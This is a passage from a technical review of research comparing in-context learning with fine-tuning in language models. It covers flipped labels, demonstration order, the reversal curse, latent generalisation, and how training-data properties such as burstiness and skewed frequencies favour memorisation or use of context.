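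*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion weights, learned tasks with flipped labels. They included transformers, state-space models (which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention) and hybrids of the two. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't learn flipped labels from a few examples, but Kumar's prompts told the model to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the demonstrations. The Llama model was also instruction-tuned, which should make it especially resistant to flipped labels.

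*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) helps explain how the results can differ so much. It traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify sentences when given up to 12 demonstrations. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. Later heads compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. This is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a supervised method, though the ability to recognise a complaint or a compliment comes from the weights.

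To see what changes when labels have meanings, the researchers gave each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with the same labels exchanged. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the words' meanings, then

margin with ordinary labels = R + P

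margin with exchanged labels = R − P

so the two measurements determine both. In Qwen3-4B, R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. With ordinary labels the margin was 5.4, which means odds of about 220 to 1 for the demonstrated label. With exchanged labels it was 0.4, or odds of only 1.5 to 1. When the two influences are this evenly matched, a modest change in the model, the task or the instruction could decide which one wins.

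The influence of the labels' meanings varies with model size. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, Gao and Gao found that the larger models followed swapped labels better, and that certain attention heads in them did more to limit the influence of the words' meanings. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar trend with images. Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion weights improved with more demonstrations, and the largest were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. For ordinary tasks, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that demonstrations helped proprietary models less than open ones, and attributes this to the proprietary models' stronger priors.

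Demonstrations strongly influence which answers a model will consider. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight descriptions of cats, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models answered "dog" at most 12 per cent of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers encoded the right answer almost perfectly, but later layers replaced it. When the demonstrations used a mixture of nonsense labels, models assigned 42 to 67 per cent of the probability to those labels and less than 0.2 per cent to "dog".

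Liu presents this as evidence against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but it fits supervised learning rather well. An ordinary classifier never outputs a label that was missing from its training set, so one that has seen only the label "cat" will answer "cat". Language models thus readily limit their answers to the labels in the prompt, even when they tend not to follow its use of familiar words.

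Correctly labelled demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited demonstration sentences to reverse their sentiment, for instance by changing "can" to "can't", and updated the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below what the model achieved with no demonstrations. The prompt had in effect become a training set from the wrong distribution. That would harm a supervised learner too, so the result doesn't distinguish in-context learning from supervised learning.

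### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly by giving one model the same examples in a prompt and through fine-tuning. The task has almost no meaning that could interfere. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which one can picture as a point on a grid. A straight line separates the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud".

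Llama3-8B received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, in the same order both ways. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each training set size, then tested the prompted and fine-tuned versions on all 10,000 points.

The two methods reached similar accuracy at a similar speed, and both fitted the examples almost perfectly. The fine-tuned model was more confident. The models differed most clearly in how they filled in the rest of the grid, especially when they had few examples. The prompted model tended to extend a label to other points that shared a number with an example. If (12, 80) was a Baz, it leaned towards Baz for other pairs with 12 first or 80 second. It also favoured lines near the diagonal, where the answer depends only on which number is larger.

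The researchers tested these two habits by rotating the line. At 0 and 90 degrees only one of the numbers matters, which suits the first habit, and at 45 degrees the larger-number rule is exactly right. The prompted model was most accurate at these angles, although the task should be about equally hard at any angle. The line that best fitted the model's answers was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60, so both errors were towards 45 degrees.

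A prompted model can have a bias and still be a supervised learner, because every learner must prefer some functions to others to generalise from a few points. But no designer chose this bias, which probably came from pretraining on text in which people often compare numbers. The same tendencies appeared in Qwen3-8B and in two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights. They were weaker when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing".

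Confavreux and colleagues also recorded the network's activations at the last token of each query and calculated the cosine between the activations for every pair of inputs. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, pointing in opposite directions. In the prompted model, different inputs had distinct activations through every layer. The activations for points that had appeared as examples in the prompt were also more similar to one another than to those for new points with the same label, so they reflected whether the prompt contained a point as well as how to label it.

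The collapse seems closely tied to learning the task by fine-tuning. It also happened in Qwen3-8B, and it persisted when the researchers froze the matrix that turns the final activations into token scores. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the collapse but did not make the model resemble the prompted one. The researchers showed that the collapse and the different pattern of errors occur together, but not that the first causes the second.

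They consider their results more consistent with a model that uses its pretraining to infer the task than with one that literally runs gradient descent in the forward pass. The biases suggest this, although gradient descent on pretrained features could also produce some of them.

### Order as information

When the examples came in random order, reshuffling them made little difference to the prompted Llama model. But when the labels strictly alternated (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud and so on) and ended with Rud, the model answered Baz to every query, even for points that the prompt had labelled Rud. This happened with all ten sets of examples. Longer patterns, such as one that repeated only after eight labels, had little or no effect.

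An ordinary supervised learner has no way to predict a label from the order of the examples. Still, the model's answer, Baz, is a reasonable prediction of the next token. Alternation accounts for every label in the prompt, and if coin tosses had decided the order, 20 labels in a row would alternate perfectly only about once in 500,000 tries. The model is using evidence that supervised learning ignores by assumption, but the user meant the order to carry no information.

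Kossen and colleagues found a related effect with ordinary labels. They showed models a run of correctly labelled demonstrations followed by an equal number with flipped labels, or the flipped ones first. After seeing both, the models' predictions favoured whichever kind had come last, whereas a learner that treats its data as an unordered set would have favoured neither. This too makes sense for a reader of text, in which later statements often correct earlier ones.

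Some attention heads in transformers also work against this preference. Gao and Gao identified about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B that lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin for the right answer but left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt.

The order of demonstrations can affect accuracy even on ordinary tasks, where nobody has arranged the examples in a pattern. In 2021, researchers found that reordering a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effect in newer models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and in GPT-5 nano. For most tasks, they tried ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Order affected accuracy nearly as much as the choice of examples did. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across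 orders of the same set, and 2.3 points across different sets in the same order.

Larger models generally varied less, although GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. Li and colleagues found good orders by trying many on spare labelled data, but an order that worked well for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average for another. They did not test the full GPT-5 or Claude models.

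### Which method learns more from the same data?

Earlier studies had suggested that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning to unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most of these studies had compared large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones, sometimes 175 billion weights against 350 million. They instead compared the two methods in the same OPT models, an open family with 125 million to 30 billion weights, using the same number of examples.

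One experiment used 16 pairs of sentences to teach models, by either fine-tuning or prompting, to judge whether the first sentence implied the second. It then tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that merely check whether two sentences share words. Fine-tuning scored 11 percentage points higher than prompting on average in models with 13 billion weights, but the two were about level in models with 30 billion. The results of both methods varied widely depending on which 16 examples were used.

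The comparison used the same examples for both methods, but it was not fair in every respect. Fine-tuning went through the examples 40 times, while the prompt contained them once. Mosbach and colleagues also found that fine-tuning's success on unfamiliar data depended on when they stopped training, and they got some of their best results by using that same data to choose when to stop.

It is hard to say exactly how unfamiliar a test in natural language is, or whether the model has seen the data before. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing languages. In one, a grammar builds strings of digits from small pieces. One piece is 31 or 123 with equal probability, another is 65 or 645, and a third is 987 or 87. Further rules determine how the pieces combine. A program can check with certainty whether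 a string belongs to the language.

After seeing examples, each model had to distinguish new correct strings from strings with a single mistake by assigning the correct ones a lower loss. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct string ahead of an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning raised all 18 models (0.5 to 13 billion weights) above 0.99. With at most 32 examples in the prompt, the average for each model family ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. These figures come from different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also scored higher for most models when the number of examples was equal. Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B scored nearly as well with prompting alone as with fine-tuning.

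The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some rules of the grammar after the model had learned it. Both methods then did about equally well, but they did well only on the language closest to the original. This doesn't quite agree with Mosbach's result. Ghosh and colleagues also found fine-tuning ahead on one of Mosbach's datasets, and they attribute the disagreement to poorly controlled natural data.

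Two of their findings are especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a prompt as a training set. Supervised learning normally goes through the same examples repeatedly, and doing so improved fine-tuning, but repeating the examples in a prompt made performance worse. The choice of symbols also makes no difference to a conventional learner that starts from scratch, but when the researchers kept the grammar and replaced the digits with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining, performance fell much more with prompting than with fine-tuning.

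Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings had high or low loss under prompting and fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Some of that fall may occur because losses vary less between strings once a model has learned the language well. Still, the result does not support the idea that prompting comes to resemble fine-tuning when there is enough data.

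### Fine-tuning also has priors and order effects

A fair objection is that much of this compares a real prompted model with an ideal supervised learner. Kossen and colleagues say that their "conventional learning algorithm" is an idealisation, and they cite earlier work in which unfamiliar labels also hurt fine-tuned models. Sequential gradient descent is also sensitive to the order of examples. In the number task, the fine-tuned model also did best at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, as expected when both methods start from the same pretrained network. Mosbach and colleagues add that fine-tuning is sensitive to its random initialisation, a source of variation that prompting doesn't have.

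The reply succeeds against any argument that rests only on the existence of biases or order effects, but it is weaker against arguments about how those effects arise. A fine-tuned model answers a query without the training examples in its input, so it has no sequence of labels to continue. The order of the examples can affect the model only through training, and a developer can reshuffle them on every pass to even out the effect. In a prompt, the examples always have some order, and the model has learned from billions of passages that order matters. Confavreux and colleagues tested alternating labels only in prompts, so the size of this difference is unknown.

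Prior knowledge also affects fine-tuning and prompting differently. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold this knowledge, and can keep changing them until the model follows the new labels. In a prompt, the demonstrations have to outweigh the labels' old meanings again at every query. This could explain why Ghosh's 18 models performed almost equally well after fine-tuning but very differently when prompted.

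However, overwriting may make it harder for fine-tuned models to apply what they have learned to similar tasks. Confavreux and colleagues expect the collapse into two clusters to have this effect, but they have not tested it.

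## How the same information generalises from weights and from context

A model can draw different conclusions from the same information depending on whether that information is in its weights or in its context. The difference appears when a question goes beyond what the information states, so researchers test models on questions whose answers can be inferred from the training material but are not stated in it.

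### Rules and resemblances

In their 2022 comparison of weights and context, Chan and colleagues used items with two features, only one of which determines the label. Suppose the features are shape and colour. The model learns that a red circle and a blue circle are both *dax* and that a blue square is *wug*, and then has to label a red square. (With A and B for the shapes and X and W for the colours, it sees AX, AW and BW, and the query is BX.)

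Shape alone accounts for the labels of all three examples, while colour can't, because the two blue items have different labels. A model that has learned to label by shape calls the red square *wug*. A model that goes by overall resemblance should give each label about half the time, because the red square shares its colour with a *dax* and its shape with a *wug*. Chan and colleagues call the first behaviour rule-based generalisation and the second exemplar-based.

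The researchers gave their small transformers vectors in place of shapes and colours. To put the information in the weights, they trained a network on the three combinations with fixed labels and filled its context with items that didn't help. To put it in the context, they first trained a network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, which it could solve equally well by rule or by resemblance, and then showed it the three combinations in a prompt. The network followed the rule completely when the information was in its weights, but divided its answers evenly between the two labels when the information was in the context. A third label in the context let the researchers tell this even split from random guessing.

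A linear model can produce both answers from the same examples. Four numbers describe each item, marking whether it is a circle, a square, red or blue, and the labels *dax* and *wug* are +1 and −1. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the model scores a query by adding up the examples' labels, each weighted by the number of features that example shares with the query. A single linear attention layer can carry out this step. For the red square, the red circle contributes +1, the blue circle 0 and the blue square −1, so the two labels tie. If gradient descent continues until the model fits all three examples, the weights are +1 for circles, −1 for squares and 0 for both colours. The red square then scores −1, or *wug*. Real transformers are not linear, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why long training might produce a rule that a quick comparison would not produce.

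Language models fit this pattern less closely. Chan and colleagues gave the in-context test to a model with 70 billion weights, with words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The model already favoured colour, so they compared its answers with those it gave to a control prompt in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well. It relied more than in the control on whichever feature determined the label, so it was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based at all. The researchers did not test in-weights generalisation in these models, since that would have meant retraining them on controlled data.

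Training the small transformers on sequences that required a rule made them follow rules in context, but enlarging them did not. In-context learning therefore generalises from exemplars by default, though suitable training can change this. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language, which combines words according to rules, provides such training, and that only larger models benefit from it.

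### The reversal curse

These results suggest that general knowledge is better stored in the weights, at least in small networks. Facts, however, generalise better from context. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on "A is B" generally can't answer a question that requires "B is A".

They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in which the name came first, such as one about Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In another 30 facts, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order. The largest model gave these percentages of correct answers to newly worded questions:

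| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

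GPT-4 seemed to have the same problem with real people. It named celebrities' parents correctly 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents and asked for their celebrity child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training, and GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap. When the original statement was in the prompt, models reversed it easily.

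The reversal curse is less surprising from the standpoint of supervised learning. Training on sentences that begin with a name fits a function from names to descriptions, and there is no theoretical guarantee that the learner will also acquire the inverse function, just as a network trained to label photographs of dogs isn't expected to be able to draw them.

Still, the weights contain enough information to work out the answer. By Bayes' rule,

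P(name | description) = P(description | name) P(name) / Σ P(description | other name) P(other name)

where the sum runs over all the names, including the right one. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the other 29. The right name then has a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.029), or about 0.95. A model trained in the forward direction can supply every number in this calculation, but a forward pass that starts from the description apparently doesn't carry it out.

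### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with placing the same documents in its context. The model answered the same test questions in both cases.

With all the sentences about Berglund's fictional celebrities in its context, Gemini reversed the facts almost perfectly. After plain fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, although random guessing among the four possible names for each question would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, and the right name was never one of them.

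Context beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on a dataset of 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to judge whether glon were more or less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may partly explain this, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered the in-context score on Berglund's data. On syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), fine-tuning did better than chance, and context did much better than fine-tuning.

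The most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with invented words. Context had a moderate advantage over fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, even though the researchers put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt to avoid interference. Plain fine-tuning also got some reversals right. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and, from other sentences, that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles stated only the parent category. In a smaller Gemini model, with 8 billion weights, plain fine-tuning beat context on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of context depends on the model's ability to use it.

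The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, or to draw inferences from a document with the rest of the dataset in its context, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and often beat it on the others. The added sentences contain no facts from outside the dataset, but they make explicit what it only implied. For the celebrities, they include the reversals, so the fine-tuned model no longer has to infer them when questioned.

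### Why a stored fact depends on its cue

Latent generalisation is the ability to answer questions whose answers follow from learned information but were never stated in it. The name comes from maze experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but ran straight to the right place when they later needed them. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when the information is in their weights, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure.

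They describe training in terms of an input x, a task t and an answer f(x, t). For instance, x might be "Plato taught Aristotle" and t "Who did Plato teach?" After training on this pair, they expect a model that has also learned to reverse other facts to behave as follows:

| Question | Statement in the prompt | Statement only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | correct | correct |
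| Who taught Aristotle? | correct | usually wrong |

Gradient descent changes the weights so that each cue in the training data produces its answer. The loss does not reward making the same fact available from other cues, however likely those cues are to come up later. Berglund and colleagues called the gradient "myopic" for this reason.

A Hebbian memory that stores France–Paris as W = vkᵀ has the same limitation. The key k for France retrieves the vector v for Paris. Multiplying the transpose Wᵀ by v gives k when v has length one, but a forward pass uses W, and the vector for Paris need not resemble any stored key. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, hypothesise that rigid key-value storage of this kind causes the difficulty with reversals.

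The left-to-right order in which language models read and write may also cause reversal failures. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families to test whether the failures occur because models don't understand that *father* and *son* are inverse relations. For some people, the training text included only "A is the father of B". Under the best conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" with over 95 per cent accuracy, although the text never stated that fact. They were right at most about half the time on "Who is the father of B?", even though the text did state the answer. They did better on the first question because it kept A before B, as in the training text.

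The same gap between forward and reverse questions appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, so ignorance of inverses can't explain it. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. A diffusion model, which doesn't generate text from left to right, showed no gap. Zhu and colleagues conclude that order is the main cause of reversal failures.

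An experiment with codebooks in *Latent learning* shows that order can't be the whole explanation of latent generalisation. Each codebook assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents define a codebook, and others use it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the definitions included every pair, but the researchers left some pairs out of all the encoded messages. The trained transformer could recite these definitions, and it could encode with the omitted pairs when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on messages made only of those pairs was close to zero. Reciting and encoding both go from input to output, so reversal can't explain the failure.

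Zhu's models could infer that B was A's son, probably in part because A alone was a strong cue for B. The codebooks all share the same 40 inputs, so only the combination of codebook and input identifies the answer. Such associations also mattered in a version of the animal dataset from *Latent learning*. An ordinary transformer handled reversals fairly well when similar animals had similar properties, but did worse when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy and resemblance helped less.

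This account also helps explain the contrast with the red square test, where the task stayed the same and only the input was new. The network had learned to label items, and it labelled another one. A reversal keeps the information but changes the task. In-weights learning can generalise widely across inputs for a practised task, as expected of supervised learning, and still be rigid when the task changes. In an exploratory test that supports this, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented version of differentiation, and it did about as well on new combinations of functions as on those in its fine-tuning data. Ghosh and colleagues' results with invented languages, where fine-tuned models recognised new strings, are also consistent with this.

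The models were also trained on different data. Chan's small transformers learned to use their context from sequences of items with random labels, so learning rules would not have helped them. Gemini learned from ordinary text, in which a writer often states something in one form and relies on it in another. None of these experiments ran both kinds of test on both the weights and the context of a single model, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributes to the results.

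### Supplying the missing cue

If a fact is accessible only from the cue it was learned with, the obvious remedy is to train the model with more cues. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversals than models trained the standard way. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training objective instead. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on reversed celebrity facts, while Llama scored zero. A similar fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

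Such methods make reversals work, but the model may still not have learned the fact in a form it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with two kinds of training. In masked language modelling, the network predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. In the other method, which suits ordinary left-to-right models, the model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden and then learns to predict the full sentence. When the copy hides the name at the start of the sentence, the model has already read the description before it must produce the name.

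Accuracy on reversed questions, in per cent, was close to zero with ordinary next-token training and much higher with either method, unless the researchers never hid the first name:

| Data | Masked language modelling | Masked copy, then full sentence | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

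The last two rows don't allow a direct comparison of the two methods, because they come from a BERT model with 340 million weights and a Gemma model with 4 billion. But the zeros clearly show that the models learned to go from description to name only when training had made them predict the name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a shared representation. If a network stored one fact for use in both directions, its activations for the two directions should be unusually close or differ in a consistent way. They were not close in either model. For the Gemma model, a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reversal from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. For the masked language model, the probe confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that each direction is stored separately, although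 the probe could have missed a nonlinear link.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added seemingly uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data rather than adding reversed facts. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, these sentences are enough for a one-layer transformer to reverse the facts it has learned.

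The proof relies on gradient descent's known tendency to favour weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and a rough measure of its complexity. For example, suppose a matrix holds the strength of each association for one couple, Alice and Bob. The columns stand for the person in the question and the rows for the person in the answer, with Alice first in both. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower left entry to 1. No training sentence fixes the upper right entry, x, which is the association from Bob back to Alice.

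Without the identity sentences, the matrix has rows (0, x) and (1, 0). Its nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the reverse association never forms. The identity sentences put 1s on the diagonal, and the rows become (1, x) and (1, 1). Now the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0, and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The simplest matrix that fits the training data therefore includes the reversal. (The full proof has many couples and also represents the relations *husband* and *wife*, as vectors that point in opposite directions.)

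The method worked less well in real language models. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. With identity sentences added to the training data, it answered about half the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone. The plain identity sentence for Alice did not work, so it had to take the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and the forward facts had to appear several times as often. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, and would answer that Bob's wife was Bob.

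It may be easier to leave the weights unchanged and put the original document in the context. In *Latent learning*, transformers could solve both the reversals and the codebooks when a retrieval system always supplied a relevant document, usually among irrelevant ones. The transformers first had to learn to use such documents from training examples that contained both a statement and its use. Without those examples, accuracy was about 12 per cent on reversals and 6 per cent on codebooks.

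### Reasoning from stored facts

A model that can write out its reasoning can recall facts one at a time, in the form in which it learned them, and then combine them in its context. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on articles about invented categories. Another model then wrote sample reasoning for a handful of questions, and they used reinforcement learning on 974 further prompts to reward correct answers.

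On syllogisms, the resulting model did about as well as one with all the articles in its context. The more important test used a second set of invented categories, which the model knew only from fine-tuning on the articles and had not been trained to reason about. It reasoned almost as well about this set, while augmented fine-tuning, which had covered only the first set, did no better on the second than plain fine-tuning. The model had learned a way of using stored facts that carried over to new ones. Both fine-tuning baselines had also gone through reinforcement learning, so that can't explain the difference.

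Strict reversals, in which no other chain of facts leads to the answer, remained hard. Reasoning produced better results than fine-tuning alone, but they were still well below the in-context result. For the fictional celebrities, Chaudhry and colleagues had first trained the model to produce every name at random, so that none was ruled out as an answer. The fine-tuned model without reasoning still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question. A bias towards familiar answers, which had pushed the earlier Gemini model below chance, therefore cannot fully explain this failure.

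When the reasoning model succeeded, it did so by trial and error. To find the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through more than 20 other celebrities and what each had done before it reached Dominic Mullins, who matched. Every step went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This is roughly the Bayesian calculation from earlier, done one name at a time. The method fails if the model never generates the right name or gets what someone did wrong. The dataset has only 120 names, and the method would presumably be much harder to use on everyone mentioned in a pretraining corpus.

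### Instructions in the weights

Instructions raise a similar problem, since a model may learn the text of a procedure without learning to carry it out. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short Python functions that map one integer to another. The training data included both code and worked examples for 100 functions, but only code for another 100. The model then had to apply the functions in the second group when the prompt identified them only by name.

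Training on the code alone achieved little. The best results came from first teaching the model how code relates to behaviour, using the functions that had examples, and then showing it the code of the others. After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37 per cent of the time. It learned more from code than from plain English descriptions, and it needed to see each function introduced in varied wording. The codebook transformer had also seen other definitions in use, but its training had no separate stages and it was not pretrained on language. Either difference might explain its failure.

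Learning from instructions can also avoid the biases of an unbalanced set of examples. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Its accuracy varied with the shift when it learned from examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, and was steadier when it learned from program code for the ciphers. Combining code and examples worked best.

In the experiments with Python functions, training on one piece of code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples. This comparison does not count the first stage of training, in which each of the 100 practice functions came with 30 examples. Even after this training, the model carried out the functions less reliably than when the code was in its prompt.

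## What training data favour memory or use of the context

Training need not teach a network to use its context if the network can answer every training question from memory, or to memorise if the context always supplies the answer. In their 2022 Omniglot experiments, Stephanie Chan and colleagues kept the network the same, varied the training data and recorded which strategy it learned.

### Bursts, rare characters and changing labels

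Some of the training sequences were bursty, meaning that the query's character appeared three times in the context. A second character also appeared three times, because otherwise the network could succeed by repeating the most common label without looking at the images. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew every image at random from about 1,600 characters, so the query's character appeared in the context of only about one in 200. A larger share of bursty sequences raised accuracy on the in-context test and lowered it on the in-weights test.

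With 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, the researchers also increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. Both trends continued when they rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800 characters. With more characters, the network saw each one less often and so had fewer chances to memorise it, but this explains only part of the effect. A network trained on 1,600 characters memorised them more slowly than one trained on fewer characters, even when both had seen each character equally often.

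Varying the labels between sequences also encouraged in-context learning. The researchers gave each character several possible labels, then picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout. (Words behave somewhat like this, since "bank" usually keeps the same meaning within a passage.) If a character has two equally likely labels, a model relying on memory can be right only half the time, but an earlier example in the same sequence shows which label is correct.

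More varied handwriting generally strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, which was less expected. In the simplest version of the data, every occurrence of a character was the same image, and in the most varied version each occurrence could be any of 20 people's drawings. This variation makes characters harder to recognise whichever strategy the network uses, but it evidently hampers memorising more than it hampers matching one drawing with another.

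*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) finds that repetition can shorten training. On an in-context recall task, repeating items within a sequence made the ability to recall them emerge up to four times faster, and repeating items across sequences made it emerge up to twice as fast, at some risk of overfitting. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends burstiness to real language tasks, where a context can resemble the query to any degree. It finds that the examples in a context also need to contrast with one another, or the model learns to copy their labels indiscriminately. The second repeated character in the Omniglot sequences guarded against a similar shortcut.

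Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance on the in-context test when trained on the data that produced in-context learning in the transformer, although they had the same number of weights and the researchers tried many training settings. LSTMs did learn from context in Xie's artificial language, so this failure is specific to these data rather than a general limit of recurrent networks.

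### A skewed distribution can support both

In the experiments so far, every character was equally common, and no network became good at both tests. Chan and colleagues then drew the 12,800 characters from Zipfian distributions with different exponents α. An exponent of 0 makes all characters equally common, and higher exponents concentrate more of the data on a few characters.

With α = 0, the ten most common characters make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data, and the network learned only to use its context. With α = 3, the top three make up 97 per cent, and in-context learning disappeared. With α = 1, the top ten make up about 29 per cent, the character at rank 1,000 comes up about once in 10,000 draws, and the network did well on both tests. It memorised the common characters and used the context for the rest. It did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent.

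Natural languages also have an exponent close to 1, which might help to explain why language models have both abilities. However, the researchers warned that the best exponent could differ under other training conditions. Skewed data may also have a drawback. The theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* shows that heavy-tailed pretraining data, in which unusual tasks are not too rare, help a model select the right task when prompts differ from its training data, but make it generalise less well, particularly when data are scarce.

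### How unusual are these data?

Some of the data properties that favour in-context learning are consistent with the assumptions of supervised learning. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's account allows any distribution P, including one with rare classes, skewed frequencies and varied handwriting. These properties depart only from engineers' habit of balancing datasets.

Burstiness and changing labels conflict with the textbook assumptions if each labelled image counts as one example, because the images within a bursty sequence are not independent and a character whose label changes has no fixed target. There is no conflict if the whole sequence counts as the input, as the preceding text does in next-token prediction.

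So the outer training process is still supervised learning, with a more complicated input. If that input contained independent images from a balanced dataset, seeing the other images would rarely help the network label the target image. Bursty data change what is useful for the network to learn, but not the loss or the training algorithm.

### In-context learning can fade

Even when training produces in-context learning, the ability may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment using only bursty sequences and trained for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier study. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the decline in in-context learning was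 not visible in the loss.

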